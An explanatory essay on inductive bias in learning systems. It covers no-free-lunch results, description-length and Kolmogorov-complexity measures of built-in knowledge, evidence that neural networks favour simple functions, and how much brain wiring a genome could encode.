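# How much must be built into a learning system before it can acquire its own knowledge and objectives

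## What inductive bias is and why every learner has some

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another that fits the same data equally well. Every learner faces that choice, because data alone never single out one rule. The record of past sunrises fits the rule that the Sun rises every day, but it fits equally well the rule that the Sun rises every day until next Tuesday and then never again. An animal or a computer program that expects a sunrise next Wednesday is relying on its inductive bias as well as the record.

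Neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree widely about how much must be built into a system before it can acquire its own knowledge and form its own objectives. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues for a great deal, on the grounds that most animal behaviour comes from brain wiring that the genome lays down for particular tasks. On a middle view, evolution or an engineer supplies a general learning rule and a few drives, and the rest comes from experience. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, comes near this view in a passage Zador quotes, which compares intelligence to a cake whose bulk is learning from unlabelled data, with labelled examples as the icing and reward as the cherry. A third view is that almost nothing need be built in if there is enough data and computation. Richard Sutton, who helped found the study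 of learning from reward, comes closest to it. His 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research warns against building human ideas about thinking into machines.

Even Sutton's answer to how much must be built in is more than zero. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, cite his example of success, image-recognition networks that had "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances" built in. Convolution means applying the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. They add that networks with even weaker built-in structure have since largely replaced these networks.

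Most of the evidence in this dispute concerns artificial neural networks. These consist of many simple units, each of which combines its inputs and passes on a result. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. If every one of N units connects to every other, the network has roughly N² weights, so a thousand units need about a million. For a given layout, the weights and a threshold for each unit determine what the network computes.

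Gradient descent is the usual way to find good weights. A program measures the network's error on some examples, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this step, often millions of times.

### Eight functions that fit the same data

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from fit with the observed examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). He argued that a learner with no such basis could do no better on new cases than a program that stores its examples and looks them up.

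An exercise that Abu-Mostafa (2012), in *Learning From Data*, set for his machine learning course at Caltech is small enough to check this by counting. A function takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. There are eight possible input rows, hence 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. The learner sees five rows with their outputs: 000 gives 0, 001 gives 1, 010 gives 1, 011 gives 0 and 100 gives 1. Each row eliminates half of the functions still in play, which leaves eight. Here is what those eight return on the rows the learner has not seen:

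| Unseen row | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every row has four zeros and four ones, so a learner that takes a majority vote of all the surviving functions ties every time. More data won't break the tie, because a sixth row would leave four functions, split two against two on each remaining row.

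A person looking at the five examples will probably notice that the output is 1 whenever the input has an odd number of ones, and choose B. But G, which returns the opposite of B on every unseen row, fits the five examples just as well. Abu-Mostafa asks students to score a guess by comparing it with all eight candidates and giving it a point each time it matches a candidate on an unseen row. Every guess scores 12 out of a possible 24.

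In Bayesian statistics, an inductive bias such as the preference for B can be written as a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before the learner sees any data. A prior that gives all 256 functions equal probability reproduces the tie. If the learner instead gives the odd-ones rule a probability of 10% and divides the other 90% equally among the remaining 255 functions, the rule's probability rises to about 80% after the five rows, and the learner can predict the unseen ones. But if the true function is G, the same prior leads the learner to predict all three unseen rows incorrectly and with the same confidence.

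Ebtekar and colleagues prove the general version by the same kind of counting. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m inputs already observed, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations. At any unseen input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions return each possible output.

Holding back some data as a test does not remove the need for an inductive bias. If a learner randomly draws functions that fit its training data until one passes the test, it has in effect added the test rows to its training data, and its guesses about all other rows remain random.

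Restricting the learner to a small family of functions looks more promising, since a small family is less likely to contain a function that fits by luck, but someone still has to choose the family. Ebtekar and colleagues work with remainders after division by 19 and three observations: 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8, and 11 gives 11. The family of straight lines, a₁x + a₀, has 361 members, and the one that fits returns 0 for an input of 0. The family x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ also has 361 members, and the one that fits returns 9 for the same input. The second family is contrived, because Ebtekar and colleagues took its leading terms from a function that already fitted the data. But the two families are the same size, so size alone gives no reason to prefer the lines.

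### What the no-free-lunch theorem averages over

David Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) gives the best-known general result of this kind. It showed that for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, "as many" target functions on which the first beats the second as the reverse. The result assumes that the comparison weights every possible target function equally, counts errors only on inputs absent from the training data, and uses a scoring rule such as one point for each wrong answer. With two possible labels, every algorithm then averages an error of one half, the same as a coin toss.

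Cross-validation is the standard practice of trying several learning methods on held-back data and keeping the one with the fewest errors. The theorem implies that, averaged over all target functions, it does only as well as anti-cross-validation, which keeps the method with the most errors.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that equal weighting is itself a strong assumption. In effect, it assumes that learning is impossible, since past cases then carry no information about new ones. The theorems therefore don't show that all learning methods are equally sensible, or that every problem needs its own specially built learner, as some researchers have concluded. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the more modest lesson that no algorithm working from data alone succeeds in every possible situation, so each such algorithm has a bias.

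Wolpert doesn't defend the equal weighting as a description of the world either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he calls it a tool for proving things about other distributions. His formula expresses an algorithm's performance as an inner product of two lists. For each possible function, one list has a number that describes how the algorithm behaves, and the other has the probability that the function turns up in practice. Performance is the sum of the products of matching entries, so an algorithm does well to the extent that the two lists are aligned. Wolpert warns that showing real problems to be unevenly distributed does not by itself favour any particular algorithm, because the algorithm may lean towards the wrong functions.

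A broadly useful learner therefore needs regularities in the world and a bias that matches them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) offer evidence for both in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They measure regularity by description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a specified code. Among all strings of a given length, at most about one in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the string, so an average that weights all strings equally is almost entirely over patternless noise. Real datasets compress far better than such noise.

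Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on topics such as airline delays, rearranged the numbers into images, and fed them to convolutional networks designed for photographs. The tables have no spatial structure, yet the networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones. Untrained language models with random weights also gave higher probability to simple continuations of number sequences than to complicated ones. A preference for simple patterns was therefore already present in the design and the starting weights.

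It is less clear how wide a range of tasks one general bias can suit. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. They replaced a few of its fixed mathematical functions with curves tuned to a single task. Networks with the tuned curves learned four-digit addition and a nested arithmetic task two to three times faster than standard ones. Few of the gains carried over to other small algorithmic tasks, and many tuned designs did worse on those tasks than the standard transformer. The gains on English text and computer code were small but transferred much better. Teney and colleagues read these results as a challenge to the idea that one architecture can be optimal for a vast range of tasks. The results are weaker evidence against the claim that one can be good enough for most of them.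 The study also leaves open whether the loss of generality is inevitable, since it did not tune a design on several tasks at once.

### Where bias can sit

Built-in bias can enter a learning system at many points, though people often picture it as a store of facts. Some of these points are easy to overlook when adding up what a designer supplied.

- Architecture, the layout of units and connections. A convolutional network uses one set of weights across the whole image, so whatever it learns about a shape in one corner applies in the other corners too.
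- Starting weights. A network that begins with weights from earlier training on photographs will generalize from ten new pictures differently from a network that begins with random weights.
- The learning rule. Zador asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. A polynomial with five adjustable coefficients can pass through all four points and continue to 42, while a rule that penalizes the higher powers leads to 10.
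- The reward function, the rule that scores outcomes and so drives a learner's updates. A program that learns tic-tac-toe only from penalties for losing has no reason to prefer a win to a draw. Add a point for winning, and the same games lead to different play.
- Input format. Teney and colleagues include a version of addition with the digits in reverse order, which earlier researchers had found easier to learn. Carries run from the units upward, so a network that writes the units first can work out each digit as it comes.
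- The order of examples. The perceptron, a very early learning algorithm, looks for a line that separates two groups of points, and it adjusts the line for one misplaced point at a time. Many lines separate the same points, and the one on which it stops depends on which points it corrected first.

A human user can also supply a new bias for each problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods work this way, taking as input both the data and a set of candidate hypotheses that the user has chosen. One can then justify the method as doing the best possible with those hypotheses, without claiming that it suits every problem. This is a good reply to the sceptic, but the user's choice still counts as part of what the system had before learning, even if its code doesn't record the reasons for that choice.

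### Two loops, and where the first bias comes from

Organisms may have useful biases simply because their ancestors learned them through evolution. This explanation involves a fast inner loop, in which an individual learns, and a slow outer loop, which shapes the learner. A childhood or a training run is an inner loop, while evolution and design are outer loops. Teney and colleagues' experiment included small versions of both. They first tuned the curves, then froze them and trained new networks from scratch.

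Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to show that the outer loop needs a bias as well. In the model, each creature in an infinite population is wired to compute some function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures that return that number survive. The first three days bring 4, 8 and 11. If the population began as an even sample of all possible functions, the survivors do no better than chance when day four brings a new number, and only about one in nineteen of them survives. Selection has removed every creature that failed on 4, 8 or 11, but this doesn't affect how the others respond to a new number.

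Real evolution avoids this problem because it never started from an even sample. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules form simple computing arrangements more readily than complicated ones, so functions that simple circuits can compute were over-represented from the beginning. If they are right, evolution's starting bias came from physics and chemistry, and selection built on it for billions of years. The argument establishes that this first bias existed, but not how large it was or how much bias an animal needs at birth.

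### Knowledge, learning machinery and objectives

"Innate" here means present before the individual has any experience or, for an artificial system, fixed before training begins. Different kinds of things can be innate, and Zador gives animal examples of each.

Some inductive bias is knowledge. Mice respond defensively to a looming shape, which may protect them from birds of prey. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

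Learning machinery is the equipment that acquires knowledge. Rats have cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, that become active when the animal is in a particular place. These cells form a map the first time pups explore outside the nest, so the tendency to form maps is innate. The content of each map comes from experience, and a new map forms whenever the rat enters a new environment.

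An objective is what a system's behaviour is organized to bring about. Sharks are innately attracted to the smell of blood, which gives them something to pursue without specifying where the prey is. A system's objective can differ from the reward function used to train it. For example, a tic-tac-toe program penalized for losing could end up organized around blocking its opponent's lines, which is related to avoiding losses but is a separate aim.

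The categories overlap in real animals. Monkeys raised without ever seeing a face prefer faces the first time they see them. That preference requires some knowledge of what a face looks like, and it gives the monkey something to seek out. It probably also helps the monkey learn, since looking at faces more often gives it more practice at telling them apart.

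## How to measure built-in knowledge in bits

An inductive bias can be measured by choosing a code and counting the bits needed to write a hypothesis in it. This count is the hypothesis's description length in that code. If the code gives short descriptions to hypotheses that turn out to be true, whoever chose it already knew something, and the number of bits saved measures how much they knew.

For example, there are 256 functions of three binary inputs. An unbiased code lists a function's eight outputs in order, so every function takes eight bits. The odd-ones rule, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, is written 01101001. A designer who suspects that this rule is true might instead use a code in which 0 stands for the rule and a 1 followed by eight outputs stands for any other function. The odd-ones rule then takes one bit, and each of the other 255 functions takes nine.

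### Why a probability corresponds to a code length

The designer could not have made every codeword short. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where one ends. The codeword 0 therefore excludes every other codeword that begins with 0, which is half of all the possibilities. A three-bit codeword uses up an eighth of them, and an L-bit codeword uses up a fraction 2^(−L). These fractions can't add up to more than 1, a limit known as the Kraft inequality:

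Σ 2^(−L(h)) ≤ 1, summed over all hypotheses h

*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that codes and probability distributions are interchangeable. Any prefix code defines a prior that gives an L-bit hypothesis a weight of 2^(−L), because these weights, like probabilities, can't add up to more than 1. Any prior also defines a prefix code, in which a hypothesis of probability P takes −log₂ P bits, rounded up to a whole number. Halving a hypothesis's probability therefore adds one bit to its description.

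Under the earlier prior, which gives the odd-ones rule a probability of 10%, specifying that rule takes 3.3 bits and specifying any other function takes about 8.15 bits, before rounding. A uniform prior takes eight bits for every function, so favoring the odd-ones rule saves 4.7 bits if that rule is right and adds 0.15 bits if it is wrong.

### Paying for a rule and for its exceptions

Most useful rules have exceptions, and a fair count has to include those too. The minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, does this. In its two-part form, a learner picks the hypothesis h that minimizes

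L(h) + L(data given h) = −log₂ P(h) − log₂ P(data given h)

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and the second is the number needed to record whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose the data are yes/no labels and there are three candidate rules. Recording where a rule goes wrong takes about 0.29 bits per label if it is wrong 5% of the time, and about 0.08 bits if it is wrong 1% of the time.

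| Hypothesis | Bits for the rule | Total bits, 1,000 labels | Total bits, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, list every label | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Short rule, wrong 5% of the time | 60 | 346 | 2,924 |
| Long rule, wrong 1% of the time | 400 | 481 | 1,208 |

The short rule gives the lower total number of bits with 1,000 labels, but the long rule does with 10,000, because its extra 340 bits then remove more than 2,000 bits of exceptions. Nobody therefore has to specify the rule's complexity in advance.

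Goldblum and colleagues counted bits this way for networks that classify small photographs. Their total included the bits needed to correct the network's predictions, the compressed weights, and the program that defines the architecture and decompresses the weights. This was far fewer bits than listing the labels would take.

For a neural network, the length of the rule depends on the precision of its weights. A computer may store each weight in 32 bits, but in ordinary statistical models the best precision is roughly ½ log₂ n bits per parameter for n examples, or about seven bits for 10,000 examples. Beyond that, extra precision adds more bits to the description of the weights than it removes from the description of the data.

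A list of weights can also contain bits that don't affect what the network computes. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) deals with this by defining a function's description length as the length of the shortest hypothesis that produces it. If a layer has 40 units, for example, reordering them along with their connections doesn't change the function. There are 40! possible orders, so a code that records the order wastes about 159 bits.

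### How many examples a bit is worth

Description length also limits how badly a hypothesis that fits the data can do on new cases. Suppose a learner finds an L-bit hypothesis that fits all m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples is at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

The proof starts with a hypothesis whose true error rate exceeds ε. Such a hypothesis fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With enough such hypotheses, some will fit by luck. To keep the total probability of this below δ, we allow each hypothesis a probability of δ × 2^(−L). The Kraft inequality ensures that these probabilities add up to no more than δ. Setting e^(−εm) equal to δ × 2^(−L) and solving for ε gives the formula.

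A simpler version applies to a finite family of hypotheses and replaces L ln 2 with the logarithm of the family's size. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) use it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* to explain why a learner with no preference among functions does worse as its family of hypotheses grows.

For a target error of 1% with 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), a learner needs about 28,200 examples for a 400-bit hypothesis and about 7,400 for a 100-bit one. Each bit of correct prior knowledge therefore reduces the number of examples needed by about 69 (ln 2 divided by 0.01), or by only about seven if an error of 10% is acceptable.

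The bound holds only if the examples are independent draws from the same source as the future cases, and if someone fixed the code before seeing the examples. Anyone who designs the code afterwards can assign a one-bit codeword to whichever hypothesis fits them best, and the bound then guarantees nothing about future cases.

Even then, the formula gives a guarantee, not a prediction of how many examples a learner will need, which can be far fewer. For the odd-ones rule at 3.3 bits and an error of 1%, the formula gives about 690 examples. But there are only eight possible inputs. If they are equally likely, about 50 random draws will include all eight with 99% probability, and a learner that has seen all eight knows the whole function even if it has no bias at all.

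The exchange rate between bits and examples also depends on which bound one uses. Few large models fit their training data perfectly, and Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a bound that allows for training errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new cases exceeds the training error by no more than

√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Because of the square root, holding this gap to 1% for a 400-bit hypothesis takes about 1.4 million examples, and each bit accounts for about 3,500 of them. Anyone who converts built-in bits into saved data should therefore state the target error and the bound used.

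### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of machine

Each code above was made for one problem, but a programming language can serve as a code for every problem, since a program can describe anything a computer can produce. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on some fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly doesn't.

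In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this into a prior that gives a hypothesis h a weight of roughly 2^(−K(h)). His ideal learner adds up the predictions of every program that reproduces the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. Every computable pattern has a weight above zero, so the learner can come to predict any of them given enough data.

This can look like a learner with nothing built in except a taste for short programs. But short on which machine? The invariance theorem gives a partial answer. The argument in *Meaningful Information* treats a description as two parts, one that specifies a machine and one that is a program for that machine. Suppose V and U are both universal. Any program for V will run on U if an interpreter for V comes first, so

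K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where c is about the length of the interpreter and does not depend on x. The same holds in the other direction, with a different constant.

The constant c hardly matters for very large objects, but it can matter a lot for the amounts of data that real learners have. An interpreter of 10,000 bits is small for software, yet at 69 examples per bit it adds about 690,000 to the number of examples the guarantee requires. For any hypothesis, one can also construct a universal machine on which that hypothesis has a one-bit program, so choosing the reference machine is a way of building in a bias.

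Goldblum and colleagues mention an image-recognition network with near state-of-the-art accuracy whose definition fits in 280 characters, or 2,240 bits at eight bits per character. But this code relies on PyTorch, a large software library that already contains code for convolution and gradient descent. The definition would be far longer if it had to run on a processor with no other software. A genome poses the same problem because it specifies a brain only through the cells that read it.

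### What the shortest program costs to find

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That string would have a description much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Researchers instead compress an object as well as they can and report the compressed size as an upper limit on its complexity.

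Searching only among short programs is possible in principle, but it quickly becomes infeasible as the programs get longer, even for a learner with ample data and a very good prior. By the bound above, 7,400 examples are enough to trust a 100-bit hypothesis that fits them all. But there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to test them all.

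Description length also ignores how long a program runs. Leonid Levin, one of the founders of complexity theory, proposed adding log₂ of the running time to the length, so doubling the running time adds one bit. Real architectures have stricter limits. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer does a bounded amount of computation for each input, so it cannot run many short but slow algorithms. A built-in bias towards things that are quick to compute, or easy for gradient descent to find, may be more useful to a practical learner than one would expect from its length in bits.

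### Evidence that neural networks favour simple functions

Nobody sets out to give a neural network Solomonoff's prior. There is fairly good evidence that ordinary networks have something similar anyway.

Goldblum and colleagues made number sequences from small arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which starts 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured the probability that versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence grew longer, roughly as in Solomonoff's prior, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more strongly than much smaller versions did. GPT-3 had already trained on a huge amount of text, so it could have learned this bias. The researchers' tests on untrained GPT-2 networks are better evidence of a built-in bias, although the simplest of these tests measured complexity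 only by the length of a repeating block.

Mingard and colleagues studied a system small enough that they could measure the prior directly. Their functions take seven binary inputs, which gives 128 input combinations and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this 100 million times. They measured a function's complexity from its 128 outputs, using a Lempel-Ziv measure based on a standard compression method.

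The probability that a random network computes a given function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a random network is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity, whereas a function picked uniformly from the whole set is almost certain to be complex. If the probability fell only slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), the chance of landing at a given level would double with every ten bits of added complexity, and complex functions would soon dominate.

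*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already reported the simplicity bias in a similar network. But earlier work had no good way of changing the bias, so some other property of the networks could have explained their success on new data. Mingard and colleagues found that they could weaken the bias in networks whose units use the S-shaped tanh function by increasing the spread of the random starting weights.

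They trained networks with a small spread and a large spread until each fitted 64 of the 128 rows, then tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks with the small spread made far fewer errors. When it was very complex, both kinds did badly. A learner with no bias did no better than chance on any target, as expected. With the large spread, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but this bias towards simplicity was too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

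In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen level of complexity. Raising this limit beyond the target's complexity made the unbiased learner steadily worse but barely affected the strongly biased network, which seldom learned the more complex functions even when they were allowed.

Mingard and colleagues also used the prior to predict the outcome of training. They multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by a measure of how well the best functions at that level fitted the data. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks reached. This suggests that most of the simplicity bias in these experiments came from the architecture and the starting weights, with gradient descent adding less. Mingard and colleagues don't rule out that training adds other useful biases, and think these probably matter a good deal in large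 language models.

It is unclear how far this carries over to larger systems. In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one referee called the seven-input setting "extremely unrealistic". Mingard and colleagues replied that the network can represent all 2¹²⁸ functions and can easily overfit, which is the behaviour they wanted to explain, and that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave similar results. The referee did not change that view. Mingard and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, where a larger spread again led to more errors on new images. Those systems are too big for the full calculation, so these experiments show only that the pattern looks the same.

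Another referee asked whether existing theory already explained generalization in very wide networks. That theory shows that a network generalizes well when its built-in bias aligns with the target. Mingard and colleagues replied, reasonably, that this does not explain what the bias is or why it so often suits real data.

My main reservation would be about the word "simple".

The Lempel-Ziv measure depends on repeated stretches in a list of outputs, and it can give different results from other measures of simplicity. A very short program can compute the odd-ones rule for any number of inputs, but the rule is known to be hard for gradient descent to learn when there are many inputs. Networks are biased towards functions that are simple for networks, which only partly overlap with those that are simple for a programmer.

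In a position paper, Wilson argues more broadly that a learner does not need a small family of hypotheses if it has a soft preference for simple ones. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that rises steeply with the power of each term. It can fit pure noise exactly, but given points on a straight line it returns a straight line. Wilson thinks large networks behave in much the same way, and cites work in which larger trained networks compressed to smaller files than smaller networks did.

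A neural network that can memorize random labels can still generalize well when trained on real ones. Some people cite this as evidence that deep learning requires a new theory of generalization. Measures based only on what a network can fit don't explain it. Wilson argues that bounds based on description length do, because a network that has learned real labels compresses well, unlike one that has memorized noise. He cites one such bound, which shows with 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on a standard set of small photographs.

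This is a good answer to the puzzle about memorization, but it doesn't measure what a designer built in. As Wilson notes, the bound is valid for any prior, including one that the network never used. A tight bound shows that the trained network has a short description, but not how much of that description was there before training. Wilson considers it an open question why larger networks favour compressible solutions.

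### How a count goes wrong

The most common mistake is to count every bit used to store a network's parameters as built-in knowledge. By that count, a network with a million 32-bit weights has 32 million bits of built-in knowledge and, at 69 examples per bit, would need about 2.2 billion examples to guarantee an error of at most 1%. But if the starting weights are random, a short program and a 32-bit seed can reproduce all of them, so they add almost nothing to the count. Counting parameters can also underestimate the built-in knowledge of very small networks, because a few weights can encode a lot of information in their digits.

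A count of built-in knowledge can easily leave out choices made by people, such as hyperparameters. These are settings that a designer fixes before training, such as the number of layers or the size of each training step. Picking one option from a list adds log₂ of the list's length in bits, so trying 1,000 settings and keeping the best adds about ten bits. Goldblum and colleagues imagine using 20,000 held-back examples to choose among 100 million models. The choice adds under 27 bits, and they calculate with 99% confidence that the winner's error on new data would exceed its error on those examples by less than 3.4 percentage points. Selecting from a list therefore adds few bits, but the list itself may contain decades of engineering, as may the learning code and the software beneath it.

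The count should also include the input format. In *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025) trained simple networks to add using different rules for carrying from one digit to the next. With the right input format and carrying rule, some networks generalized far beyond their training examples. If a person has already split the numbers into digits and lined them up, the network has much less to learn.

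Two careful counts can still disagree because they compare the learner with different alternatives. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, measure the bits that a task requires beyond its training data. They find the probability that a hypothesis chosen at random from those that fit the training data also reaches a target error on test data, then convert that probability into bits. In the seven-input problem with 64 rows unseen, a random choice among all fitting functions gets every unseen row right with probability 2^(−64), so a perfect score requires 64 bits. Getting at least 58 rows right requires only about 38 bits.

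The number of bits falls if the comparison is restricted to a set of networks that already suits the task, even though the task is the same. Boopathy and colleagues find that neural networks supply a large amount of inductive bias compared with other flexible kinds of model. However, they extrapolate these figures, because good hypotheses are usually too rare to turn up in a sample. They fit a curve to the errors of the hypotheses they sample and use it to estimate the number of much better ones.

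Finally, a prior can be strong and wrong. Suppose a designer gives the odd-ones rule a probability of 99.9% and divides the remaining 0.1% equally among the other 255 functions. If one of those is true, its code length is about 18 bits, compared with eight if the designer had no preference, and the guarantee for an error of 1% requires about 690 more examples. If the designer gives the true function a probability of zero, its code length is infinite and the system cannot learn it from any amount of data.

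Wilson describes experiments that bear on this choice between a strong preference and an outright ban. Some networks had a symmetry fixed in their architecture, such as giving the same output when the input is rotated, while others only had a preference for it. The networks with the preference often did as well as the constrained ones when the data had the symmetry, and they did significantly better when the symmetry was only approximate or was missing.

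## How much a genome can say about a brain

The human genome can hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits, and a list of the brain's connections would take roughly 600,000 times as many. This mismatch, called the genomic bottleneck, limits how much of an adult brain's wiring evolution can pass on directly, although the limit is looser than it first looks.

### The basic count

DNA is a chain of four kinds of base, so each position takes two bits. The human genome has about three billion positions, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is 0.75 GB. Zador rounds this up to 1 GB, while Peck and Waxman (2025) put it at about 700 MB in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*

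Zador assumes that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses (connections to other neurons) each, or 10¹⁴ in all. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ bits, or about 37, so listing the target of every synapse takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes. That is about 620,000 times the size of the genome.

The list leaves out the strength of each synapse, which would add a few bits per synapse. Zador thinks strengths matter less than targets here, partly because synapses are too noisy for a precise value to mean much. The list also uses about 8.5 bits per synapse to record the order of each neuron's targets, which is unnecessary. Dropping the order reduces the total to 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits. Both corrections are small compared with the factor of 620,000.

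### Why published gaps differ

Published estimates of the gap range from about 10⁵ to more than 10⁶. Their authors mostly agree about the biology but count different parts of the brain and round differently.

| Source | Neurons and synapses | Bits for the list | Genome | Stated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zador | whole brain, 10¹¹ × 10³ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 1 GB | at least 10⁶ |
| Shuvaev and colleagues | cortex, 10¹⁰ neurons | at least 10¹⁵ | about 10⁹ bits | 10⁵ to 10⁶ |
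| Koulakov | cortex, 10¹⁰ × 10⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ (400 TB) | about 1 GB | about 10⁵ |
| Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory | cortex | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ (280 TB) | "about one hour" of video | 400,000 |

Zador's "at least six orders of magnitude" is a little more than his round numbers support. The gap exceeds a factor of a million if a typical neuron has 10,000 synapses instead of 1,000, or if much of the genome doesn't affect wiring.

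Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, count only the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and round the genome down to 10⁹ bits. With 6 × 10⁹ bits, the gap they calculate falls from a factor of a million to about 170,000.

The 400,000 figure comes from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's press release about that work, *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*. To get this ratio, the release would have to divide 280 TB by 0.7 GB. The slides in *Brain evolution as a machine learning algorithm*, by Koulakov, one of the researchers, lead to the same ratio by dividing 400 TB by 1 GB. The release doesn't show how the 280 TB was calculated, but spread over 10¹⁴ synapses it comes to about 22 bits each. Koulakov's numbers give a similar 21 bits if the order of the targets is ignored, so the 280 TB may have come from that calculation.

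Estimates of the gap between the information a genome can hold and the information needed to list every connection in the brain are accurate to about a factor of ten. By all of these estimates, the genome is far too small to hold the full list.

### A worm whose wiring would fit

The same count gives the opposite result for *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, whose genome is large enough to list every connection. A table with a yes or no for every ordered pair of neurons has 302² entries, or about 9 × 10⁴ bits. The worm's genome has about 10⁸ base pairs and can hold 2 × 10⁸ bits, about 2,200 times what the table needs. Even with eight bits for the strength of each connection, the table would fill less than half a percent of the genome.

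The wiring is also largely the same from one worm to the next within an inbred strain, as one would expect if the genome fixed it in detail. The genome could do this with rules much more compact than a table of connections, even though it has room for such a table.

The human genome is only about 30 times longer than the worm's, but the human brain has over 300 million times as many neurons. If every base were used to list the targets of synapses, a genome of human size could specify the connections of about 330,000 neurons with 1,000 synapses each.

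### How much of the genome counts

Much of human DNA could change without noticeably affecting survival or reproduction. DNA that selection never shaped may influence how a brain develops, but it holds no information about what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. An estimate of built-in knowledge should therefore start from the share of the genome under purifying selection, where mutations tend to leave their carriers with fewer descendants.

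Geneticists find this DNA by comparing species. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, describes the logic as survivorship bias, because over tens of millions of years important bases tend to survive while mutation changes the others. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, looked at DNA insertions and deletions that occurred after two species diverged. These changes fall at random in DNA that doesn't matter, so the distances between them follow a predictable pattern. Real genomes have more long stretches without insertions or deletions than this pattern predicts, and Rands, Meader and colleagues estimated the amount of protected DNA from the excess.

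The method finds roughly 70 million protected bases for human and mouse, and about 110 million for human and horse, which are closer by this measure. Rands and colleagues explain the difference by turnover, the gain and loss of functional DNA in each lineage over time. Extrapolating to the present, they estimate that 8.2% of the human genome is functional, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%. The extrapolation assumes that the total amount of functional DNA stays constant, which they acknowledge they cannot formally justify.

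Other estimates depend heavily on the threshold. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, which draws on 240 mammal species, cites an estimate that about 13% of the genome is under some degree of constraint. The share is 3.5% at a strict threshold applied base by base. Comparisons across all mammals can also miss DNA that became important recently. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* describes regulatory DNA that is conserved specifically in primates and still shows signs of selection in living people.

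A much larger figure of 80% comes from ENCODE, a project to catalogue biochemical activity across the genome. The project counts DNA as functional if at least one of its tests detects activity there. Rands and colleagues object that the figure then depends on which tests the researchers chose and where they set their cutoffs.

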